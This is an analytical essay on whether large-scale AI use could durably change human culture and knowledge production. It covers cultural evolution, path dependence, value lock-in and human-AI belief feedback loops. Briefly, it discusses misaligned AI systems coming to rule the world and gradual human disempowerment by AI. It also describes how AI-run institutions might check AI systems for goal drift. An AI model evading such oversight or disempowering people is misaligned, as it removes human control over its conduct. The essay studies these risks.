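# Whether large-scale AI use could shift the long-run trajectory of human culture and knowledge production

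## What a shift in the trajectory of culture would be

More than a billion people, about one in eight, now use AI systems to write, search, learn and make decisions, and researchers use them to produce science. Two kinds of system matter most for culture. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and generate new text. Recommender systems rank posts, films, products or people to determine which ones a user sees first.

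Two fields study parts of the question of whether large-scale AI use could change where human culture and knowledge end up, generations from now or later. Researchers in cultural evolution use experiments and historical data to study how the things people learn from one another change, usually over years or centuries. Macrostrategy is the study of which present events and choices most affect the very long-term future. It covers time scales of up to millions of years and relies mostly on argument. It is easy to treat a finding from the first field as if it had the very long-term consequences studied in the second.

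The number of people who use a tool is a poor guide to its effect. A billion people could use one daily for shopping lists and leave culture much as it was. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small fraction of bots, behaving at random, markedly improved how well people on a network coordinated.

### Culture and knowledge production

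"Culture" is an awkward scientific term because some scholars stretch it to the whole of collective human experience, while others think nobody can measure it (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*). *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines it more narrowly as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquired from other people. This covers knowledge, values, practices and styles, such as how to prove a theorem, whether to lend money at interest, or how to lay a table. A recipe for baklava is culture in this sense, but a liking for sugar isn't, because nobody has to teach it.

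Knowledge production is the part of culture in which people find things out, check them, store them and teach them. AI could affect these activities differently. It could speed up discovery while checking stays slow, or improve storage while fewer people learn what is stored. The claim that AI helps science may therefore be true of one activity and false of another.

Cultural traits also affect one another as they change. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) treats culture as a system of interdependent beliefs, practices and objects. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, but most of their cars also had the steering wheel on the left because they imported them from countries that drove on the right. This gave drivers a poor view when overtaking, and Jansson thinks the mismatch may have helped push the country to switch sides. A new trait may die out if it does not fit with those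 around it. It may also set off a cascade of changes, as when one long vowel shifted in Middle English and the neighbouring vowels moved in turn.

### Machine culture

Cultural evolution needs variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that different versions of a trait exist, as when one cousin adds cumin to the family's lentil soup and another adds lemon. Transmission means that people learn the trait from others, as when a daughter learns her father's version of the soup. Selection means that some versions become more common than others because people adopt them at different rates, as when the lemon version spreads through the family over the years because people like it better.

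An AI system can influence each of these points. The daughter asks a chatbot for a version with miso and gets a soup that nobody in the family has ever made. Her brother, who never learned their father's recipe, asks for "lentil soup" and cooks the result, so he gets his recipe from a machine instead of his father. A video platform puts one soup at the top of many feeds, which favours it before anyone has tasted it. If the brother then posts his results online, a later model may learn from the post. Researchers call this a human-AI feedback loop, in which models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from the people they influenced.

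Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate. Their main claim is that AI affects variation, transmission and selection at the same time. They compare this to Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China brought new variation into warfare, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived taste for classical ideals changed selection.

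The board game Go is one well-measured example of AI changing human culture. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. As scored by a later Go program, professionals' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after the match. Players didn't only copy AlphaGo, but also began to make moves unlike both its play and older human play. This is good evidence that a machine can add to human culture. But every game of Go ends with an undisputed winner, and it is unclear how far the example applies to parts of culture that have no such test, such as recipes and moral views.

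People also shape AI models through selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people choose between a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In this way, developers build some of today's tastes into systems that others will learn from.

The framework does not predict which direction a shift would take. Brinkmann and colleagues label their list of possible effects tentative, and several of those effects could go either way. Image generators might draw more people into creative work or crowd them out of it. Chatbots might preserve a dying language by teaching it, or weaken it by "correcting" its speakers' writing with a model trained on too little of the language. Three years later, Han and colleagues still listed how to connect short behavioural experiments with long-term evolutionary dynamics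 as an open question for research on mixed human-AI populations.

### Temporary changes, changes of level and changes of trajectory

Suppose a craft tradition holds 1,000 techniques and its members add ten a year. After t years they have K(t) = 1,000 + 10t. Now suppose AI use harms the tradition in one of three ways:

- A temporary change: people forget 50 techniques at the start, then recover five a year until they have them all back.
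- A lasting change of level: people lose 50 techniques for good but go on adding ten a year.
- A change of trajectory: people lose nothing, but from now on they add nine a year.

| Techniques after | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI effect | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Temporary change | 965 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Change of level | 960 | 1,050 | 1,950 | 10,950 |
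| Change of trajectory | 1,009 | 1,090 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

After one year, the change of trajectory amounts to one missing technique, which no survey would detect. It exceeds the lasting loss of 50 techniques only after year 50, but after a thousand years it is twenty times as large. A five-year study would therefore rank the three harms in nearly the reverse of their long-run order.

The philosopher Toby Ord analyses the same kinds of transformation in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots how much value humanity realises at each moment and examines how shifting the curve up or down, moving it earlier or later, or stretching it changes the area under it. He would call the permanent loss of 50 techniques a "loss" and the fall from ten a year to nine a "slow-down". In the second case, the tradition takes 100 years to get where it would have got in 90, so the new curve is K(0.9t).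 Ord's curve measures value, though, which a count of techniques does not. Culture also varies along more than one axis. Its trajectory, meaning the path that a culture or body of knowledge follows over generations, can change direction so that people end up with just as many techniques but different ones.

Ord also asks whether a change would have happened anyway, which weakens many claims about lasting effects. If an AI system produces a proof this year that mathematicians would otherwise have found in fifteen years, the gain lasts fifteen years, unless having the proof early changes something else. Agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so any one group's invention of it probably only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet arose once, and Ord thinks it is a better candidate for a lasting change in trajectory.

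In laboratory experiments, solutions that people learn from a machine are sometimes passed on to later learners and sometimes lost. In a 2022 experiment described by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people could imitate an AI system's unintuitive but better solution, but the learners who came after them did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), a later transmission experiment, found that machine-discovered strategies did persist in human populations. The conditions for this included people being able to learn the strategy, pass it on, and see that it worked better.

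### Path dependence

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. People often use the phrase to mean only that history matters, and the political scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that this loose usage has made the term less precise. He writes the next outcome of a process as a function of its history so far, x(t+1) = G(h(t)), where G may yield probabilities instead of a definite result. He distinguishes outcome dependence, in which the outcome in a given period depends on what came before, from equilibrium dependence, in which the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on it.

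Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but outcomes can depend on history even when the long-run equilibrium does not. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat at a given time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Page's other example is the settlement of the American West. Gold strikes and trails determined which region filled up first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually, even without the gold.

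Similarly, AI could change what every decade looks like without changing where culture ends up. A lasting shift in trajectory requires equilibrium dependence, which means that the long-run probabilities of different outcomes depend on the history of the process. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, the economic historian Paul David reserves the term "path dependence" for random processes with this property.

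### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is a stronger notion. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) calls a feature of humanity's future locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, leaving "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". Suppose five writing systems each have a 20 per cent chance of being the world's main script in a thousand years. If an event then raises one script's chance to 90 per cent, that event is a lock-in, even if the script is still a minor one at the time.

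The three researchers mean the probabilities that a very well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. Nobody has that observer's data, so in practice a claim of lock-in is an estimate of what such an observer would conclude. An advantage of the definition is that it doesn't depend on whether anyone *could* reverse the change, so a ruling group that is able to repeal a law but never will has locked it in just as firmly as one that has lost the power to repeal it.

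The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but points out that it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he prefers to use the concept of persistent path-dependence. An effect meets his definition if it could easily not have occurred, will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime (assuming that lifetime is long), and predictably changes the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

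These conditions are hard to meet together. If heavy reliance on chatbots caused the death of a small language that would otherwise have survived, the loss would be contingent and probably permanent. But hardly anyone could say whether it would make the world of 100,000 years from now better or worse, so the third condition would be in doubt. A drop in students' ability to write unaided would be more clearly bad, but schools could reverse it within a generation, in which case it would fail the second condition.

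The second condition also requires a change to last much longer than most people have in mind when they talk about lasting cultural change. Ord suggests a cut-off, which he admits is arbitrary, of at least a tenth of humanity's whole future. If that future were a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, the cut-off would be 100,000 years. A change that held for 500 years would outlive most states but cover only 0.05 per cent of the period. Historians can study change over generations or centuries, but no historical record comes near 100,000 years, so the case that a change could last that long has to rest on some mechanism that would hold it in place. The mechanisms that Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill propose are far removed from everyday chatbot use. Finnveden and colleagues look mainly to institutions run by future AI systems. MacAskill adds others, including rulers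 who never die and a lasting concentration of world power, and he expects far more advanced AI to speed the arrival of the technologies behind them.

### Why a loss of variety is not lock-in

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of expressions, ideas or topics across a population, and it can happen even while each person's own output improves. Writers on AI and culture often worry about it. It differs from lock-in, which is a fall in the number of long-run outcomes that are still likely, so a loss of variety now does not by itself show that lock-in is under way.

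A population can lose variety without locking in any particular style. Suppose every office worker in a country starts writing emails in the same cheerful style, and ten years later they all write in a terse one. Variety was low throughout, but no one could have predicted at any point what the style would be in a century.

Lock-in can also occur without uniformity. Finnveden and colleagues give the case of many independent groups that set out to colonise space in different directions, after which they can never coordinate again. The future is then varied, but the lack of coordination is locked in. Forethought describes a political version, in which defence becomes so much easier than attack that several powers, each with its own values, hold their shares indefinitely. On a smaller scale, Jansson notes that railways in neighbouring countries have different track gauges, and each gauge is hard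 to replace because the trains fit it.

Still, a loss of variety can narrow what comes later if people cannot get the lost variants back. For example, if the last people who know a technique die and nobody has written it down, some futures become less likely. A finding that AI users' essays resemble one another more closely does not show whether people could recover the lost variety.

### Four questions for the evidence

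Four questions apply to all evidence on AI and culture, whether it comes from arguments, models, historical records, experiments or observation of what people now write.

Determining whether AI has had an effect requires a comparison with what people would have said, believed or discovered without it. Ord's worry about things that would have happened anyway applies to this comparison. The size of any change also matters, because it has to stand out from the usual drift in words, fashions and research topics.

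A study can directly test whether a change lasts only if it continues after people stop using the system. For cultural change, it should ideally run until new people have replaced the original users, because what matters is what those users pass on, such as something a parent learned from a chatbot and then taught a child.

The test of whether a shift's direction was predictable is a forecast made beforehand, because almost any change looks natural in hindsight. Guilbeault and colleagues cite work in which researchers used the pattern of published papers to predict which discoveries different scientists would make almost simultaneously. But they argue that the better AI models become at describing a culture's present position, the worse they become at forecasting its path, because people now use the same models to act within the culture. If that is right, AI could have a real, large and lasting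 effect that no one would have the chance to steer.

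## Arguments that AI could fix values for a very long time

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI could hold a society's values in place for 100,000 years or more. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They focus on whether this is feasible and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to do it.

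### How an institution could keep its goals

The founders would first need to record their values in enough detail. Writing doesn't capture enough. For example, nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. An AI system could spend years going through hard cases with the founders, and later judge cases they had never considered. If engineers learn to emulate brains in software, the founders could store their own minds.

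The record also has to survive. Suppose each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1 in 100 chance of corruption. A majority vote among three copies gives the wrong answer about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. Each extra pair of copies costs little and cuts the error by a large factor. The calculation fails if a single event damages all the copies, such as a meteor strike on the data centre that holds them. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace lost ones, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the record.

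Stored values also need someone to act on them. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version. Its systems would not need to be smarter than people, and it could use slow, expensive methods because it could stop rivals from deploying anything faster. The founders might also accept an AI heir whose values were close to theirs, since the alternative is a long line of human heirs, each with slightly different values from the last. If nobody solves even this easier version, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world.

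Copying protects data from corruption, but it doesn't stop a system from changing its goals as it learns. The proposed remedy, which has no human equivalent, is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the original system before an important decision, brief it and ask for its verdict. To guard against a slanted briefing, the institution could brief several copies differently and have them debate the decision. Systems that have learned a lot would work under the supervision of less experienced ones, take tests in simulated crises, and return to an earlier saved state whenever their job allows.

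The weak point is that the original knows less than the systems it has to judge. An official from 1700 might reject vaccination if it were described as injecting healthy babies with material from a dangerous germ. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an incomplete summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the checker would need a very high bar for objecting, which could let slow drift through. An institution that feared drift enough could instead ban the inquiries that raise such questions, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

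Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. The premise is that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving to settle space. Natural disasters are a smaller problem, because they threaten the whole planet mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and machines can run on other sources of energy.

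The three researchers consider the steps about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep carrying out the stored values faithfully, because they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that the values could last for millions of years on Earth, which a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

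MacAskill's essay for Forethought adopts this argument and adds several mechanisms. Some would give people more control over the future. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI system to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Mortal rulers could get a similar result by choosing the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with designed preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. If a dictator chose these preferences, the subjects would sincerely approve of the regime, and it wouldn't need secret police.

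Designed beings could also freeze values in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that makes each generation agree with the last will keep the beliefs it held when it gained that power. People might even edit themselves. A zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, or make themselves want to obey a teacher and want to keep that desire.

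Other mechanisms would remove causes of upheaval. New inventions would stop unsettling society once people had discovered all the major technologies, a point called "technological maturity". Rivalry would stop causing upheaval if one group held most of the world's power, or if defence kept a lasting advantage over attack. Space settlement might give defence that advantage. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and the rule for dividing them up would affect civilisation for as long as it lasted.

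A group could fix values for a very long time without having complete control at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of only 10 years in power. They use those years to secure another 20, and the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the terms keep doubling in length, 14 of them cover 163,830 years. Leaders with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term have about a 23 per cent chance of surviving all 14. That is high for such a span, but the chance falls towards zero as more terms follow. For the regime to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk of losing power must also shrink from term to term. If it halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. No one has data on which pattern is more realistic.

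MacAskill also puts a number on his overall view. He thinks the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ. If V is the value of the future and C is what happens this century, then

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C]).

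The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, once the century's events were known. The second is the uncertainty those events would resolve, which is about a third of the total on MacAskill's estimate. That is a very large share for one century, but the standard deviation would fall by only about 18 per cent. MacAskill gives no calculation for the figure, which rests on his judgement that AGI is reasonably likely in our lifetimes and would drive explosive technological development.

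### Do the effects wash out?

MacAskill is answering a common objection that the effects of anything we do now will wash out over a long enough time. People who raise it often treat extinction as the one exception, but MacAskill doubts that extinction is so different. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation within hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of eventually settling our part of the cosmos. Preventing human extinction would then mainly change who lives here. Calling that predictably good requires judging that a human civilisation would be better than its replacement, or at least not much worse, which is the kind of comparison the objection was supposed to rule out. The reply works against people who make an exception for extinction, but not against someone who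 thinks we can't predict the long-run value of preventing it either.

He also argues that constant change in the past need not continue, just as a roulette ball doesn't roll forever. The analogy assumes that culture has stable states to settle into, as the ball has slots. Finnveden and colleagues try to support that assumption by asking why past regimes fell. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, and the old religion gradually returned after his death. A world state run by officials who never died would face neither foreign armies nor the death of its rulers.

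It is hard to judge how much each cause matters, though. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, immortality would do little unless the other causes of instability disappeared too.

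They also argue, more abstractly, that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the probability is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. This argument assumes that such states exist and that the annual chance doesn't fade, and it doesn't show that anyone alive today can influence which state society ends up in.

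The economist Robin Hanson accepts that the long-run future matters greatly but rejects much of this argument. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and objected that immortality does not guarantee stable values or power. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires a single power that keeps its values stable and imposes them on everyone. He thinks only "foom", in which one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, comes close to this, and he finds it unlikely. He adds that even this power would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

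*AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared two months later, gives a partial answer. An AI-run institution could wake its founders to ask whether it has strayed, which a firm can't do. Meeting an alien civilisation could end value lock-in, but the paper's definition includes cases that end this way, as long as they last for millions of years.

It is harder to explain how anyone would gain the power to fix values. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. MacAskill argues in his 2025 essay that AI progress could turn a small lead into a decisive one, which is close to the scenario that Hanson doubts. He also describes routes that need no single ruler, such as treaties between countries that AGI systems enforce. But these still require governments to hand lasting control of their armies and police to AI systems that nobody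 can later redirect, and good data storage doesn't make that more likely.

Hanson argues again in *AI is Acceleration* that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and he expects AI systems to do the same. In his view, preventing this would take unprecedented power over descendants. MacAskill would agree, but he thinks people may soon have that power.

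MacAskill and Hanson also disagree about the remedy. In his book, MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson thinks that any central body strong enough to arrange this, or to limit competition between nations, might itself lock in the values of the day. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to fix some institutions in place to prevent something worse.

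### What ordinary mass use could do

Very little of this depends on a billion people asking chatbots for advice. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, observes that debate about the cultural effects of large models has concentrated on their immediate effects and on hypothetical futures with AGI agents. Nearly all the mechanisms above belong to the hypothetical futures:

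| Mechanism | Does it need AGI? | Does it need concentrated power? | Could ordinary mass use produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run institutions | Yes, or something close to it | Yes, at least within a country | No |
| Immortality | Probably, if it is to come soon | Yes, for a ruler's values to prevail | No |
| Designed beings | Not entirely, as developers already shape how models behave | No | In part |
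| Self-modification | Probably, if it is to come soon | Yes, for one person's choices to bind others | No |
| Technological maturity | Yes, if it is to come this century | No | No |
| Global concentration of power | No, but AGI could make it easier | It is itself such a concentration | No |
| Defence dominance | Not in principle | No, several powers can hold their shares | No |

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the main argument that starts from gradual adoption. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thinking in each.

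The cultural part of the argument starts from the fact that, until recently, only people could make and spread culture, which gave it some connection to human needs. A song that nobody wants to sing disappears, and a custom that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to disappear with them. As AI systems take over more of this work, what survives may depend less on whether it is good for people, and some of it may spread because it exploits human weaknesses. A companion app that left its users lonelier and therefore more attached to it could outcompete one that helped them make friends. Changes in the economy and the state would make this harder to reverse, because people with less money and political power would have fewer ways to demand something different.

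Mass use of current systems could begin such a process. But the full scenario's claim of irreversibility depends on AI systems surpassing human experts across many connected fields, which goes well beyond ordinary chatbots. Unlike most of MacAskill's mechanisms, the scenario doesn't require a dictator.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the disempowerment scenario leaves out most of social life. Every feedback loop in it makes the problem worse, but people interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes do the opposite of what they feel pushed to do. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He thinks a slide into disempowerment would probably meet serious opposition, which might lead to conflict, reversal or a sudden break.

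This is a good reason not to read gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička describes his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic. He also counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that might redirect the future, so drawing on more social theory wouldn't necessarily make lasting change seem less likely.

Mass use could also matter because a few companies decide how the most popular models behave. When many people ask the same model about marriage, religion or how to treat animals, one developer's decision can influence a great many conversations. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that commercial pressure will lead companies to want reliable, predictable moral judgements and to avoid controversy, so their models will tend to stick with the status quo. If he is right, advice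 from AI could make existing moral views harder to change, even if no company set out to preserve them.

Uniform advice does not yet amount to lock-in, because companies compete and often replace their models. The advice that millions of people share today could be quite different in ten years.

Ordinary AI use might have its most lasting effect by influencing the people who hold power if AGI arrives. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in modified form for over 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and AI-run institutions then enforce the same values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future without having any of the relevant technology. Similarly, a chatbot that changed the opinions of the people who later wrote the rules for such institutions could have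 a permanent effect, even if its effect on everyone else faded. This would still eventually require AGI and concentrated power.

### Cultural drift in a global monoculture

Hanson's main worry is nearly the reverse of lock-in. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that human culture is changing in directions that undermine its survival, and that the process that used to correct such mistakes has broken down. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly. Famine, war or disease weakened those that drifted into harmful habits, and their neighbours replaced them. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one worldwide elite culture. Peace and wealth have made it rare for a culture to die out, while activists change norms faster than before.

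Hanson limits this concern to norms that people find hard to change on their own. He excludes technologies and business practices because firms still try out different ones, and the bad ones fail. His chief example of a harmful norm is low fertility. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. He thinks small, insular, high-fertility religious groups such as the Amish would then come to dominate the world.

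The last prediction assumes 15 doublings in a row, one every 20 years, which would take a group of 300,000 to almost 10 billion in 300 years. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that the Amish may well change as they grow, and might even rediscover liberal values. The larger thesis is also hard to test. Falling birth rates are easy to measure, but Hanson's list of symptoms also includes excessive spending on education and overly complex law, and people disagree about whether those are harmful.

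If the thesis is right, widespread use of a few similar models could worsen the problem by further reducing the variety of norms. This extends Hanson's reasoning, but he sees AI as a possible cure. AI systems that had to compete for subsistence wages would face strong selection, which could make culture adaptive again sooner. In *Our Big Oops* he adds that these systems must be free to evolve cultures independently of human ones. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same development, in which culture changes under pressures that no longer depend on people. Whether it would be a cure depends on whether one wants culture to survive in any form or to keep serving humans.

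### The case that AI could improve moral reflection

MacAskill worries about values becoming fixed, but he thinks that with proper handling, the benefits of AI advice for people's beliefs and decisions could well exceed the harms. AI systems could check facts, forecast the effects of policies, and help people notice moral mistakes before they become entrenched. One such mistake might be denying rights to digital minds that deserve them. However, powerful persuasion could favour whoever gets it first, and a flood of clever arguments for false claims could leave people unsure which system to trust. MacAskill guesses, without offering data, that society is more likely to fail by relying on AI advice too little than by relying on it too much, because distrust and bureaucracy will slow its use in government.

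MacAskill would like AI advisers to be uncertain about morality and to try to find out what is good, because a roughly sound method of moral inquiry may lead them to correct their own mistakes. A system with slightly wrong fixed values is more likely to protect those values. Yet he doubts that companies will build advisers that inquire in this way, because companies prefer predictable answers. The same commercial pressure might make models defend the status quo. He suggests independent ratings of how well each model helps its users form accurate beliefs and make good decisions.

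Some stability may even help people keep thinking. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. MacAskill favours laws that expire unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally lapses after 19 years. Both proposals would protect people's ability to change course rather than a particular set of beliefs.

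### What arguments can establish without data

Argument is well suited to showing that lock-in is feasible, because that requires only describing one arrangement that would work and finding no fatal flaw in it. Argument can also expose hidden premises, as Hanson did when he distinguished living forever from holding power forever.

This reasoning is much less useful for estimating probabilities. Suppose lock-in this century requires AGI, a dominant power, AI systems that keep their goals, and rulers who want to fix their values. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the combined chance is 41 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 6 per cent. Both sets of guesses are easy to defend, and there are no past cases to decide between them. Adding other routes to lock-in would raise the total by an equally uncertain amount. MacAskill's estimate of "about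 a third" is best read as one informed person's degree of belief.

Some of the premises are easier to check. Researchers can test whether an AI system's goals change as it learns, and whether people who rely on the same model come to hold the same opinions.

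## Models in which people and AI converge on the same beliefs

In two recent mathematical models of human-AI feedback loops, everyone can end up with the same belief, and that belief can be less accurate than the available evidence allowed. Neither model requires AGI or a dictator, so they describe ordinary mass use much more closely than the arguments about AI-run institutions do.

### Counting the same evidence twice

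In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group trying to estimate an unknown number. Suppose 100 gardeners want to know how many days a new variety of bean takes to sprout on average. Every round, each gardener plants one bean and notes how long it takes. Individual beans vary around the true average μ with standard deviation σ, so the average of many results is a more reliable estimate of μ than a single result.

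Each gardener's private estimate is the average of her own results. After t rounds, its precision (one divided by its variance) is t/σ². She also asks a chatbot and combines its answer with her private estimate to form an aggregate belief. She weights the two by their precision, which is the right way to combine independent sources. The chatbot learns the gardeners' aggregate beliefs, combines them by the same rule, and reports the result to everyone.

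These sources aren't independent. Suppose Ana's first bean takes an unusually long 12 days. The chatbot learns this and raises its answer slightly. Ana takes the new answer as outside support and becomes more confident, and the chatbot then learns from her more confident belief, so her one bean is counted several times. Qiu and colleagues think real users and developers both make this mistake. Users treat a chatbot as a neutral third party, and developers treat users' preferences as if the chatbot had never influenced them.

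If p lists the precision that each member of the group has earned from observation, and q lists the precision that each one claims, then

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + Wq(t).

W is the trust matrix. Each entry gives the share of one member's claimed precision that another accepts, so 1 means taking it at face value and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. For one AI system and three people who never talk to each other, the matrix is:

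| Learner | from the AI | from person 1 | from person 2 | from person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 | λ1 |
| Person 1 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | λ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here λ1 is the weight that the AI system gives each person, and λ2 is the weight that each person gives the AI system.

### The threshold

Whether the double counting dies out or takes over depends on the largest eigenvalue of W, which is the factor by which borrowed confidence eventually grows or shrinks each round. To find it for a group of N (one AI system and N−1 people), suppose the AI system has borrowed confidence a and each person has b, and that one round multiplies both by η. Then

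(N−1)λ1b = ηa and λ2a = ηb.

The second equation gives b = λ2a/η. Putting this into the first gives η² = (N−1)λ1λ2, so the largest eigenvalue is the square root of (N−1)λ1λ2. It passes 1 exactly when

(N−1)λ1λ2 = 1.

The product on the left shows how much an increase in the chatbot's confidence grows or shrinks in one round trip. If the chatbot becomes more confident by one unit, each of the N−1 gardeners becomes more confident by λ2 units, and each then raises the chatbot's confidence by λ1λ2 units. If these add up to more than one unit, each round trip produces a larger increase than the last.

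With 100 gardeners and a chatbot, N is 101:

| Both trust values | (N−1)λ1λ2 | η | One unit of borrowed confidence after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | practically zero |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 1.1 | about 13,800 units |

Over the same 100 rounds, the precision each gardener gains from her own beans grows only a hundredfold, so above the threshold, borrowed confidence far outweighs new evidence. Qiu and colleagues checked this with 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0, it also approached the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

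### How wrong the locked-in belief is

Only the aggregate belief ends up wrong. A private estimate averages independent observations, so it always converges on the truth. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private estimate, but its proof deals with the aggregate belief. A gardener above the threshold would have an accurate private record of her own beans but would give it almost no weight.

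The theorem also concerns a belief that is never exactly right, but the error could be very small. Above the threshold, the weight on each round's observations is smaller than the weight on the previous round's by a factor of η. When η is 1.1, the weights shrink slowly enough for a few dozen rounds of results from the whole group to count. If the AI system also gets one observation a round, as the equations assume, the final error has a standard deviation of about 3 per cent of σ. If individual beans vary by two days, the group is typically wrong by less than an hour and a half. A gardener working alone would need over 1,000 beans to be as accurate. The cautious group with trust values of 0.05 would eventually be more accurate, but only after hundreds of rounds.

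Stronger trust makes the error larger because the first few rounds then almost entirely determine the final belief. A shared bias would do more damage. If the first beans all came from a bad batch, averaging over 100 gardeners wouldn't help, and later beans from good batches would arrive too late to matter. Later evidence would also come too late if the true sprouting time changed as the climate warmed. The model assumes a fixed truth and independent errors, so its error figures exclude the cases in which lock-in would be most harmful.

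Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but in their equations it lasts only while people keep trusting the AI system. If the gardeners stopped consulting the chatbot, their aggregate beliefs would match their private estimates in the next round. Real people would recover less easily, because few keep a separate record of what they have seen themselves. A child who learned the sprouting time from a parent would inherit only the parent's aggregate belief.

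### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

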